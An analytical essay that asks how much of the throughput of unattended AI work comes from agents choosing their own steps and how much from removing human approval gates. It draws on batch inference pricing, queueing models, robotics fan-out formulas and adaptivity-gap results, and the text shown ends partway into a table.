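# Whether running AI work unattended and in parallel requires agents or only automation

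## Automation, agency and human approval: the terms of the question

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Some software built on these models is called an agent, which means the model chooses what to do next, which tools to use and when the work is finished. Supporters credit agents with high output because many can run at the same time without a person approving each step. Simpler software can run that way too. A company can send thousands of requests to a model overnight, and a program with a fixed order of steps can also run unsupervised. It is therefore an open question how much of the output comes from letting a model choose the steps, and how much comes from not having people approve them.

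Suppose a company has 10,000 customer letters and wants to label each one (refund, technical fault, late delivery and so on) so that it reaches the right department. The company can set up the job in four ways.

| | With a human gate | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pipeline** | A program sends each letter to the model. A clerk approves or corrects each label before the program files the letter. | The same program sends all the letters. An automatic check rejects malformed labels. The clerk sees the results after the run. |
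| **Agent** | The model decides whether to look up the customer's orders, read earlier letters or settle on a label. It waits for the clerk before it files anything. | The model makes the same choices and files the letters. The clerk sees the results after the run. |

"Unattended" here means that no person approves, chooses or repairs individual items during the run. People still write the instructions, start the run and read the output.

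A company that used to have a clerk approve every label, and now has an agent working through the night, has moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right. It has changed two things at once. Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose the clerk can approve 200 letters an hour, whichever system proposes the labels. Without the clerk, the pipeline produces 5,000 acceptable labels an hour and the agent 4,000. The company sees its throughput (acceptable results per unit of time) rise twentyfold after "adopting agents", although the agent is slower than the pipeline it could have had. Writing *T* for throughput:

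*T*(agent, unattended) − *T*(pipeline, gated) = [*T*(pipeline, unattended) − *T*(pipeline, gated)] + [*T*(agent, unattended) − *T*(pipeline, unattended)]

The first bracket is the gain from removing the clerk, here 4,800 letters an hour. The second is the further change due to the agent, here a loss of 1,000. If the right label depended on facts scattered over several databases, the unattended pipeline might manage only 1,000 acceptable labels an hour. The total gain would still be 3,800, but 3,000 of it would come from the agent. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these two cases because it omits the figure for the unattended pipeline, the only one that differs. Comparing the two systems with the clerk in place would not help much either, because the clerk limits both to 200 letters an hour.

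Software vendors have made the same two changes together in their products. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveys 22 systems and examines what changed when vendors began calling their "copilots" "agents". A copilot picks a single step for the user to confirm, whereas an agent plans and carries out many steps and shows the user only the outcome. The new label thus marks a change in both who plans and whether anyone confirms. Weber worked alone, relied largely on vendors' own descriptions, and claims only that the systems are illustrative, so the survey cannot show how common the pattern is. It does record user control and the number of model calls in separate columns, which helps because this report must also treat them separately.

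### Model calls and batch inference

A model call is one request, in which software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, background and a task, and receives text in return. The model can only return text, so to look up an order it writes a request for a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs on its behalf. The software can then include the result in another call. Labelling a letter from its text alone takes one call and no tools.

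Batch inference means submitting many independent calls together for processing without interaction. The main providers sell it on similar terms. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Batch processing*, lists a price of half the standard rate and a limit of 100,000 requests per batch. Most batches finish within an hour, and any request still waiting after 24 hours expires. OpenAI's *Batch API* lists the same discount and a 24-hour window for up to 50,000 requests, and gives classifying large datasets as a typical use. Google's *Batch API* also lists a half-price rate and a 24-hour target, though most jobs finish much sooner. Jobs that have not finished after 48 hours expire without results.

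The 10,000 letters would fit into a single batch at Anthropic or OpenAI. If each call has 600 tokens of input and 20 of output (tokens are the word fragments providers charge for), the job costs $3.50 at Anthropic's batch price for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and $17.50 for the larger Claude Opus 5. OpenAI lets a customer create 2,000 batches an hour, in theory enough for 100 million requests, but customers will usually reach a separate cap on queued text first.

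*Batch Mode in the Gemini API* (Loher and Dharmadhikari, 2025), which announced Google's batch service, recommended it for tasks where the data is ready at the start and nobody needs an immediate answer. No request in a batch can use the result of another, and Anthropic does not let customers alter a batch after submitting it. A plain batch therefore has no adaptivity, meaning that later steps cannot depend on earlier results. The program around the batch can supply a little, for instance by collecting failed requests and sending them again.

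### Fixed pipelines and agents

Control flow is the set of rules that determine which step runs next, when to repeat a step and when to stop. In a fixed pipeline, a developer writes those rules in code before the run, and models only carry out individual steps. In an agent, a model makes those decisions during the run.

Much of the field takes this distinction from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They define workflows as systems that follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They say most agents are simple to build and consist of a model that uses tools in a loop and responds to the results. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop runs until the model produces a final answer, meets an error or reaches a maximum number of turns.

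The difference can also be expressed mathematically. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe an agent by its policy, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), the probability of taking action *a* at time *t* given the history *h* of observations and actions so far. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is encoded in the model's parameters. A pipeline can also branch on earlier results, but a developer has written the rules that map its history to the next step, and anyone can read them before the run starts. Loops and retries do not turn a pipeline into an agent. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on the Hugging Face site, argues that even a system in which several models play different roles and vote is scripted if all its branches and stopping conditions are knowable in advance. By the same reasoning, a plan that a model drafts and software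 then executes without deviation is also a script.

In the documentation for its Agent Framework, Microsoft asks "who should decide what happens next?" If the model should pick the next subtask, the developer builds an agent that can call other agents as tools; if the developer should pick it, the developer builds a workflow. This is the same criterion as Anthropic's, but Microsoft applies it step by step, so one process can combine scripted steps, steps that an agent handles and steps that wait for a person. Microsoft's table of design choices also lists "When to ask a human?" in a separate row. Human approval is optional in both designs. An agent can stop for approval before it uses a particular tool, and a workflow can stop at points that the developer has marked.

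Some systems fall near the line between automation and agents. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* grades systems by how much a model's output controls the program. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on what runs next. At the next level, the router, it selects one of several branches. The letter classifier is a router if its label determines which department's procedure runs, but it is still a fixed pipeline because a developer wrote all the branches. At higher levels, the output determines which function to execute and whether to continue. In Anthropic's "orchestrator-workers" design, one model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Anthropic classes this as a workflow, but the model chooses the subtasks, which puts the design closer to an agent by Anthropic's definition.

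The word "agent" has no settled meaning either. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would include the letter classifier, while OpenAI expressly excludes simple classifiers. The vendors' explanations of what agents are good for contain a more troublesome ambiguity. OpenAI's guide first defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and only afterwards adds that the model must control the workflow. Anthropic writes that autonomy makes agents "ideal for scaling tasks in trusted environments". But a pipeline that runs unattended all night is also independent and scales too. Because "autonomy" can mean either running without a supervisor or being free to choose steps, a reader can easily attribute the effects of one to the other.

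### Human gates and validators

A human gate is a point where work stops until a person approves it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats such checkpoints as ordinary parts of a workflow, alongside tools, loops and the agents themselves. Weber found that established workflow products typically start on a schedule or in response to an event and then run unattended, with optional checkpoints. A person may inspect every run, or only the cases that the system flags as critical or that fall below a confidence threshold. Nobody inspects the intermediate results between checkpoints.

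Whether a check is a gate also depends on its timing. If the clerk samples the labels after the letters have gone out, the run had no gate, because nothing had to wait for the clerk. The company still has a gate if the clerk must read all 10,000 labels before any letter leaves, but it has moved to the end of the run.

A validator is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. It may be a test suite, a schema (a formal description of the fields and values an answer must contain) or a second model call. Developers often call these checks gates, a term that can wrongly suggest human approval. The "gate" in Anthropic's diagram of a chain of model calls is a programmatic check, and in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) the gates between steps can be programmatic or model-based. Both kinds are validators because they involve no person.

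Validators differ in how much they can catch. Google's batch service accepts a schema with each request, which can enforce the form of an answer but cannot detect that a letter labelled "late delivery" in fact asks for a refund. A second model call might catch that error, unless it makes the same one. One system in Weber's survey, an assistant for choosing manufacturing equipment, uses a further model call to check whether the proposed equipment is suitable, and consults the user only when that check fails. A chain of model calls in a fixed order makes the selection, so the design removes most of the human checking without letting a model decide the sequence of steps.

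### Outer and inner control

Any job made up of many items has two levels of control. Outer control determines which items to work on and in what order, while inner control determines how to do each one. A system can have fixed control at one level and agentic control at the other.

For the letters, the simplest outer control is a loop in ordinary code that goes through the list from 1 to 10,000. Inside the loop, the program can make one model call per letter, or it can start an agent that searches the customer's records and decides when to stop. The second version starts 10,000 agents, but no model decides how many to start or which letter each receives. Anthropic's batch service already supports this arrangement. A request in a batch can use tools such as web search, in which case the service runs an agentic loop for that request, but the list of requests stays as submitted.

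An agent can also look through the company's mail, decide which letters need attention and pass each one to a scripted procedure. Microsoft lets developers wrap a whole workflow so that other agents can call it as a tool. Alternatively, a model can write the control code before the run, and ordinary software then executes it.

Researchers have begun to deliberately divide control between agents and ordinary code. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) automates the modelling of debris flows, which are fast-moving landslides of mud and rock. Agents turn a request into input files and later process the results. Ordinary code runs the simulation in between, because that part needs no flexibility. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for a similar division for the sake of reliability, in which code enforces the rules of the process and the model has freedom only within the steps that require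 reasoning.

The distinction between the two levels matters for any claim about parallel work. To start 10,000 tasks at once, a system needs a list of independent tasks, which code can often supply. Anthropic lists parallelization as a type of workflow rather than a property of agents. A model can help with outer control when nobody knows the list beforehand, or when the result of one task changes which tasks are worth doing next.

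### Why the answer matters

If most of the gain comes from removing people, designs that tightly limit what the model can do may achieve it too. A classifier that can return only one of ten labels cannot issue a refund by mistake, and a developer can test every path through a fixed pipeline before it runs. Agents offer less assurance, and Anthropic warns that their autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for errors to compound. It recommends extensive testing in isolated environments, and it advises developers to start with the simplest design and add complexity only when that demonstrably improves results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends starting with workflows. This is practical advice from people who build such systems, but neither source supports it with a measured comparison of the two designs.

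If the gain comes mainly from the model's choices, a company that uses only fixed pipelines gives up output in exchange for predictability. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. OpenAI points to work that has been hard to automate because it involves exceptions or rules too complicated to maintain.

Such work may also leave one cell of the four-way table, the unattended pipeline, empty or with very low throughput. The clerk with the letters only approves labels, so the company can remove the clerk without a replacement. In other jobs the person chooses the steps, as when a technician tracing a fault decides after each test what to test next. The company can remove the technician only if something else makes those choices, and if no one can write the rules in advance, that has to be a model. For these jobs, an agent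 makes unattended operation possible at all. The definitions cannot settle how many jobs are like the clerk's and how many are like the technician's, which is an empirical question.

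## How human approval limits throughput, and what its removal is worth

A clerk who needs 18 seconds to check a letter can approve 200 an hour, which was the limit in the example of the 10,000 letters. If each item takes *h* minutes to review, one reviewer can pass at most 60/*h* items an hour, no matter how many machines do the work or who chooses their steps. A company can raise its overall limit by hiring reviewers, shortening each review or letting some items through unreviewed.

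Suppose a review takes 3 minutes and the reviewer works a 480-minute day, which allows 160 items a day. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below unless a source is named.) Suppose also that there are fifty unattended workers, each a running copy of a pipeline or an agent, and that each worker takes 6 minutes per item. They can run for all 1,440 minutes of the day and finish 12,000 items, 75 times what the reviewer can pass. Working through the night accounts for a factor of three, since the same workers would finish 4,000 items in 480 minutes.

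If the workers run at full speed but a person must still approve their output, work piles up awaiting review. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model an organisation as a queue in which tasks compete for limited human attention. The queue is stable only if new work requires less attention than the staff can supply. Here the 12,000 items require 36,000 minutes of review a day, and the reviewer has 480. At the end of the first day 11,840 items are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 74 working days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, explains such delays by Little's law, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the throughput. It recommends explicitly capping the reviewers' workload and having software send them only as much as they can handle.

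Delays begin well before the cap. If items arrive at random and every review takes exactly 3 minutes, Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives an average wait of 1.5 × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) minutes, where *ρ* is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 6 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 28.5 minutes at 95%. It is longer if review times vary with the same 3-minute average.

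Automatic checks can also limit throughput. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of knowledge discovery with AI, finds that when checking takes far more resources than generating, the speed of checking largely determines the rate of discovery. If the fifty workers write code and the tests for each change take half an hour, the company needs to run 250 copies of the test suite at once to keep up. That much computing capacity is usually easier to obtain than 75 reviewers.

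### How many machines one person can manage

Robotics researchers met the same limit two decades ago and expressed it as a number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the fan-out (*FO*). It depends on the neglect time *NT*, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on the interaction effort *IE*, roughly the time a person needs to set it going again:

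*FO* = (*NT* + *IE*)/*IE* = *NT*/*IE* + 1

If a robot can work alone for three times as long as an interaction takes, one person can attend to three other robots in the meantime and so manage four in total. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats this number as an upper bound that holds when the robots are identical and their tasks do not affect one another.

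If workers need 6 minutes per item and each review takes 3 minutes, the fan-out is three, meaning one reviewer can keep three workers busy. Those three produce 20 items an hour, the most the reviewer can check, so the other 47 workers add nothing. If each worker could run alone for an hour, the reviewer could keep 21 busy but would still pass only 20 items an hour. Longer unattended runs therefore raise output only if each item contains more work and its review time does not grow in proportion.

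A machine can run alone for longer without being an agent. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The simplest type stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and the most capable computed the shortest route within its field of view. In 64 trial runs, participants kept an average of 1.46, 2.94 and 5.11 robots active, respectively. Programmers had written all the rules for avoiding obstacles in advance, so better scripts alone more than tripled the fan-out.

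The same experiments led Olsen and Wood to correct the formula. They had overestimated neglect time, because users stepped in early when they did not trust a robot or saw it heading for a dead end. They replaced it with activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time. The new formula implied similar interaction times for the three types of robot (3.06, 2.77 and 2.88), as expected with identical controls. This supports the formula only indirectly, because Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time itself. The formula also fitted less well when fan-out was close to one. When they slowed the bouncing robots so that each user could run more of them, the implied interaction time rose. They attribute this to the effort of monitoring many robots and switching between them. If reviewers of software agents face the same effort, *h* grows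 with the number of agents and the cap falls.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for a person. With *IT* for interaction time and *WT* for waiting time, their version is:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave. The drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. The 36% figure comes from a design in which the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, so people can hold up a system even when it does not stop for their approval. Only three participants tried each design, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

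When nobody notices a request for a decision, the reviewer's time is lost as well as the machines', and throughput drops below the cap of 60/*h* items an hour. Software that notifies the reviewer should prevent much of this. Requests can still queue, but then only the machines are idle, and the reviewer continues to work at the cap.

### Splitting the gain

Once the cap is known, we can calculate how much of a gain comes from removing the approval gate. Suppose a pipeline gets 70% of routine items right and an agent gets 85%, while on open-ended work the pipeline gets 5% right and the agent 60%. Suppose also that the reviewer recognises every acceptable result and repairs nothing.

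| Acceptable results per day | Pipeline, gated | Agent, gated | Pipeline, unattended | Agent, unattended | Agent, unattended, on the pipeline's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work (70% and 85%) | 112 | 136 | 8,400 | 10,200 | 2,914 |
| Open-ended work (5% and 60%) | 8 | 96 | 600 | 7,200 | 2,057 |

On routine work, a company that moves from the gated pipeline to the unattended agent gains 10,088 acceptable results a day. Removing the gate and keeping the pipeline would gain 8,288 of these, or 82%, and the agent adds the other 1,800. On open-ended work, the same move gains 7,192 a day, and the agent accounts for 6,600 of these, or 92%.

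These shares depend on which change comes first. If the company had switched to the agent first and kept the gate, its open-ended work would have gained 88 results a day from the agent and another 7,104 from removing the gate. The ratios are the same in either order. Removing the gate multiplies output by 75 in every case, while the agent multiplies it by 1.2 on routine work and by 12 on open-ended work. To judge whether unattended work requires an agent, it makes sense to remove the gate first, because the comparison is then between two systems that the company could leave running overnight.

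If a validator discarded every failure before review, the reviewer would see only good results and would pass 160 a day from either system. The agent would then have no throughput advantage while human approval was still required.

The last column of the table accounts for cost. If an agent costs 3.5 times as much per item (another invented figure; only experiments can supply real values), the money for 12,000 pipeline items pays for about 3,429 agent items. On routine work, the agent would then produce 5,486 fewer acceptable results a day than the unattended pipeline, but still 26 times as many as the old gated pipeline. On open-ended work, the agent remains well ahead.

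On a fixed budget, the agent produces more if its success rate exceeds the pipeline's by a larger factor than its cost does. An agent that costs 3.5 times as much cannot beat a pipeline that succeeds more than 29% of the time, because it would need a success rate above 100%. This assumes that there are always more items to process and that wrong results do no harm. A company with only 3,000 items, all of which matter, may reasonably pay more for the agent's higher success rate.

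### What the person was doing

The discussion so far covers only people who approve results. People in a workflow may also choose the next step or repair cases that have gone wrong, and each of these jobs needs a different replacement.

| Job | Validator | Written branch | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving results | Can replace the person for errors it is able to detect | Can send risky items to a person | Can give a second opinion, in which case it serves as a validator |
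| Choosing the next step | Can only report that a step has failed | Can replace the person if a developer knows the cases in advance | Can replace the person when nobody can write the rules, if it chooses well enough |
| Repairing exceptions | Can find them but not repair them | Can handle foreseen faults, for instance by retrying | Can repair some unforeseen faults |

**Approving results.** A program can retry each item until a validator accepts the result. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that with a perfect validator and independent attempts, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the probability that an attempt fails. On average, the pipeline would need 1.4 attempts per acceptable result on routine work and 20 on open-ended work. In practice, attempts are often not independent. For example, a pipeline that never queries the order database will fail a second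 time for the same reason as the first.

Real validators also make mistakes. One might accept 10% of wrong results and reject 5% of right ones. Of the pipeline results it accepted, 4% would be wrong on routine work and 67% on open-ended work, where the pipeline produces so many wrong answers that even a tenth of them outnumber the right ones. If an agent did the open-ended work instead, only 7% of the accepted results would be wrong. So when a validator lets through too many of the pipeline's errors, using an agent can allow the human reviewer to be removed, even if the reviewer's only job was approval.

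The validator does not have to settle every case. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a cheap check accepts an item, rejects it or passes it on to an expensive check. If a person does the expensive check on a fraction *f* of the items, the cap rises from 60/*h* to 60/(*f* × *h*) items an hour. One reviewer could keep up with 12,000 items a day by reviewing 1.3% of them.

**Choosing the next step.** Some people who choose the next step contribute judgement, while others simply know something that the system does not. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the second case, with several agents sharing one person who answers at most one question per period. An agent that is buying supplies and does not know the longest acceptable delivery time can search old records, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. Each failed search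 makes it less likely that the records contain the information. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search finds existing information half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the fourth has an 8% chance.

Agents' questions to people form a separate queue, which remains when a company stops requiring approval. In 864 synthetic cases, Wang and colleagues' scheduling rule reduced the combined cost of delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. In their model, a central controller applies the rule, so the saving comes from control computed outside the agents, not from letting each agent decide for itself. The model assumes that all answers are correct and that the controller knows the probabilities. An agent that searches well can ask the person fewer questions, but it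 cannot find a preference that nobody has written down.

When a person has been choosing the steps, the gain from removing that person and the gain from adding an agent depend on each other. For example, a technician who spends 3 minutes per fault choosing tests might handle 160 faults a day and solve 90% of them, or 144. Adding an agent changes nothing if the technician still makes all the choices. Removing the technician without adding an agent reduces output to zero if the pipeline has no rules for choosing tests. If the company makes both changes, and the agent solves 60% of 12,000 faults a day, output rises to 7,200. The two changes together add 7,056 solved faults a day, and that gain can't be meaningfully divided between them.

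**Repairing exceptions.** Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. She wrote that the classic approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. People could likewise be left to repair failures among the 12,000 daily items. If 2% of the items fail and each takes 10 minutes to repair, the repairs take 2,400 minutes a day, or full-time work for five people. One person could handle the failures from only 2,400 items a day. An agent that resolved 80% of the failures would leave 48, a full day's work for one person. The company would then be using an agent for 2% of the items and a pipeline for the rest.

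Removing approval can create repair work, because errors that a reviewer would have caught come back later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI assistance saves human attention only if the review time plus the expected rework time is less than the time a person needs to do the task by hand. In their numerical example, a manual task takes an hour on average. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to review, and 15% of the results later need rework, which raises the average to 0.85 hours. Even when assistance saves time per task, it can slow the queue, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them. With enough tasks to keep a team working without AI busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when that team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. These results come from a model, but Bartolucci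 and Vivo also cite studies of AI-assisted coding in which faster writing added to the load on later stages.

### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing an item pays for itself if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the item is wrong, *s* the share of errors that the review catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose that a 3-minute review costs $2, that 5% of items are wrong and that the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Review is then worthwhile if an error costs more than $50. If 30% of items are wrong, it is worthwhile above $8.33.

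When a validator is already in place, the value of human review depends on the additional share of errors it would catch. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for a pipeline in which steps can inherit errors from their inputs. A stronger check is justified if its extra cost is no more than the product of the loss, the probability of an inherited error and the extra share of errors caught. A further factor accounts for errors that the step itself introduces, which checking its inputs cannot prevent. If the validator catches 90% of errors and a reviewer would raise that to 98%, the extra share is 8%, and the loss at which the $2 review pays for itself rises from $50 to $500.

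*Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes a broader comparison that also counts false alarms. A validator that often rejects good results can cost more than a person, even if it catches more errors.

If all items carry the same risk, the inequality holds for all of them or for none, so the company should review either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes this all-or-none rule for inspecting manufactured parts. The rule comes from W. Edwards Deming's *Out of the Crisis* and holds only under certain conditions. Selective review makes sense when some items look riskier than others. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks a draft if its apparent probability of error exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *κ* the effectiveness of review and *K* the loss from an error. This is the same inequality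 solved for *p*.

The cost of review and the share of errors caught both vary. Time spent on one item delays all the items behind it, so *θ* rises as the queue grows. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, the extra work congests the queue, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers let more doubtful drafts through. This is rational in their model, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI, suggests that attention also varies for other reasons. Participants adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some described continuing to take part in an exchange without thinking about its content. Interviews cannot measure *s*, but they are a reason not to assume that an existing gate catches most errors, especially if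 the reviewer is struggling to keep up.

The throughput figures count only right results, but the value of the 12,000 unattended items also depends on the loss from wrong ones. On routine work, the unattended pipeline produces 8,400 right results and 3,600 wrong ones, while the gated pipeline produces 112 right ones. Leaving wages aside, the unattended run is better only if the loss from a wrong result is less than 2.3 times the value of a right one. The imperfect validator described earlier would leave 7,980 right results and 360 wrong ones, raising that limit to about 22. On open-ended work without a validator, the limit is 0.05 for the pipeline and 1.5 for the agent, so even the agent needs either a validator or a task in which mistakes do little harm. The loss per error may also grow if later items build on a mistake before anyone notices it.

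## What choosing steps during a run can add in theory

If a company removes the technician who traces faults, something else has to react to the test results, but it doesn't have to be a model. Mathematicians have worked out how much it helps to choose steps based on earlier results for a range of well-defined problems. They know much less about when a model has to make those choices.

### The search for a faulty version

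Suppose a software company knows that the latest of a program's 1,024 successive versions is faulty. It wants to find the first faulty version to see which change caused the fault. Every version after that one has the same fault, and an automatic test takes half an hour to check whether a version works.

The method that needs the fewest tests starts with the middle version, 512. If it works, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault came in that version or an earlier one. Either way, 512 candidates remain. Each further test halves that number, so ten tests in total find the version that introduced the fault. No method can guarantee fewer, because nine tests with two possible results each can distinguish only 512 cases.

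These ten tests must run one after another. To get an answer sooner, the company can test versions 1 to 1,023 all at once. It can also work in two rounds. It first tests every 32nd version (31 tests), which leaves 32 candidates, and then tests 31 of those.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Hours for one search, with enough machines | Searches per hour on 31 machines, with many faults to trace |
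|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.2 |

The most adaptive search takes the longest to trace a single fault, but it has the highest throughput when there are many faults because it uses the fewest tests on each. Most of the reduction comes from the second round, which cuts the total from 1,023 tests to 62, and eight more rounds cut it to 10.

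All four searches are fixed pipelines. The ten-test search repeatedly tests the middle remaining version and discards the half that cannot contain the first faulty version. A developer can write this rule before the run and leave the search unattended. A model choosing the versions instead could not guarantee fewer than ten tests, and it would add a model call before each test.

A model's knowledge could still help. Suppose that in a single call, a model reads the descriptions of all 1,024 changes and names eight consecutive versions, which include the culprit 90% of the time. Two tests check the guess, and if it is right, three more find the culprit among the eight. If the guess is wrong, the ordinary search needs at most ten further tests, so the average is at most 5.7. This is over 40% fewer than the ten tests needed without the model, and the model doesn't control the sequence of steps,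 since a script makes the call and runs the tests.

Version 512 might not start because a library it needs is no longer available. A developer who foresaw this could have the script try a neighbouring version. If nobody foresaw it, the search stalls until a person or an agent works out what is wrong.

### The adaptivity gap

When chance affects the results, researchers compare the best adaptive strategy with the best strategy that fixes all its choices in advance. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, call the ratio of their expected results the adaptivity gap. For a class of problems, it is the largest ratio that any instance *I* can produce:

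adaptivity gap = sup over *I* of ADAPT(*I*)/NONADAPT(*I*)

If the gap is 2, a fixed plan can always achieve at least half of what the best adaptive strategy achieves.

In the stochastic knapsack problem, items have known values but uncertain sizes, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible. The same mathematics describes jobs of uncertain length on a machine with a deadline. In one of Dean and colleagues' examples, rescaled here to hours, a machine has 10 hours to run three equally valuable jobs. Job A takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, job B always takes 8, and job C takes 4 or 9 with equal probability. The best fixed order is A, B, C, which completes 1.5 jobs on average. An adaptive scheduler runs A first, then B if A took 2 hours or C if it took 6. It completes 1.75 jobs on average, 7/6 as many as the fixed order.

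Dean and colleagues proved that the gap for this problem is at least 1.25 and at most 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the lower bound to 1.37. They also studied a harsher version in which a single overflow loses everything, as when a drone's battery runs out and all its collected samples are lost. In that version, the gap is at least 2 and at most 8.47.

ADAPT is the maximum over every possible rule for choosing the next job, including any rule a model might follow, so the upper bounds apply to agents too. If the assumptions hold, no agent can get more than four times the value of the best fixed order in the ordinary version. But the bounds compare the best possible strategies, and a real agent may do worse than a good fixed plan.

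A strategy need not look at the results after every step. In the harsher version, Barak and Talgam-Cohen found that a single look at the remaining capacity multiplies the value of the best fixed plan by at most 1.69, a bound that some instances reach. If every item is expected to take up at least a share *ε* of the capacity, a number of looks roughly proportional to 1/*ε* is enough to come within a factor of 1 + *ε* of full adaptivity. They give repeated prompting of a language model as an example where each look takes time and money, and write that the extra benefit is often small. They do not prove this for language models or report any measurements.

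The bounds assume that the planner has a complete list of jobs and knows each job's value and the probabilities of its possible durations. They also assume that the durations are independent. A team asked to make a website faster has no such list, and what it learns from one task may change its estimates for the rest. The model also doesn't let the planner abandon a job that overruns. If it did, a strategy that never abandoned a job might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best value. Dean and colleagues add that the gap is meaningless for some problems, because any valid solution must react to what happens.

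### When a fixed list does half as well

Stochastic probing is the task of checking candidates that may or may not be good. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) gives the example of a company that can send introductory offers to only a limited number of email addresses. Some addresses are dead, and the company wants the active ones to reach as much of a social network as possible. An adaptive strategy waits to see whether one address works before picking the next, whereas a fixed list can go out all at once.

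Gupta and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 3 if the value function is monotone (an extra success never lowers the total value) and submodular (an extra success adds less the more successes there already are). Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019) showed in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* that the gap is exactly 2, even if a check can have more than two outcomes.

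Both proofs build the fixed list by running the best adaptive strategy on simulated results and recording which candidates it checks. The real run then checks those same candidates without looking at the results along the way. Bradac and colleagues found that the list is worth, on average, at least half as much as the adaptive strategy. The construction requires that the probabilities for each candidate be known and that the outcomes be independent.

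The assumption of diminishing returns is the one most likely to fail in open-ended work, where parts are often worthless until all of them are in place. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which an adaptive strategy then far outperforms any fixed plan. Suppose there are 100 types of item, with 100 items of each type, and each item works with probability one half. The goal is to find at least one working item of every type within 400 checks. The best fixed plan checks four items of each type and succeeds with probability (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. An adaptive strategy checks items of one type until it finds one that works, then moves on to the next type. It needs about 200 checks on average and almost always succeeds within 400, which makes it over 600 times more likely to succeed than the fixed plan. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of types.

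The best strategy is again a short script that retries in a loop until a validator accepts the result. So a large benefit from choosing steps during a run is not evidence that the job needs an agent.

The same is true of another of their constructions, which resembles an investigation that follows leads. It uses a tree ten levels deep with ten branches at every junction, where each branch is good with probability one in ten. The investigator may examine only branches that touch a single route from top to bottom, and the score is the largest number of good branches found on any one route. Examining all ten branches at each junction and following a good one averages about 6.5, while a route fixed in advance averages at most 2. This rule fits in one sentence, but only because examining a branch shows clearly whether it is good.

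### How many rounds of feedback are enough

In the examples so far, each item has its own outcome. Other jobs repeat the same choice many times, such as which of several prompts to use for each of a million letters. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. They measure performance by regret, the expected shortfall compared with using the best option every time. In the batched version, the system sees results only at the end of each batch.

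*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a fixed number of options, worst-case regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)), where *T* is the number of trials and *M* is the number of batches. The last column below leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its figures are useful only for comparing them with one another.

| Batches | Growth of regret | Relative size for a million trials |
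|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 1,000,000 |
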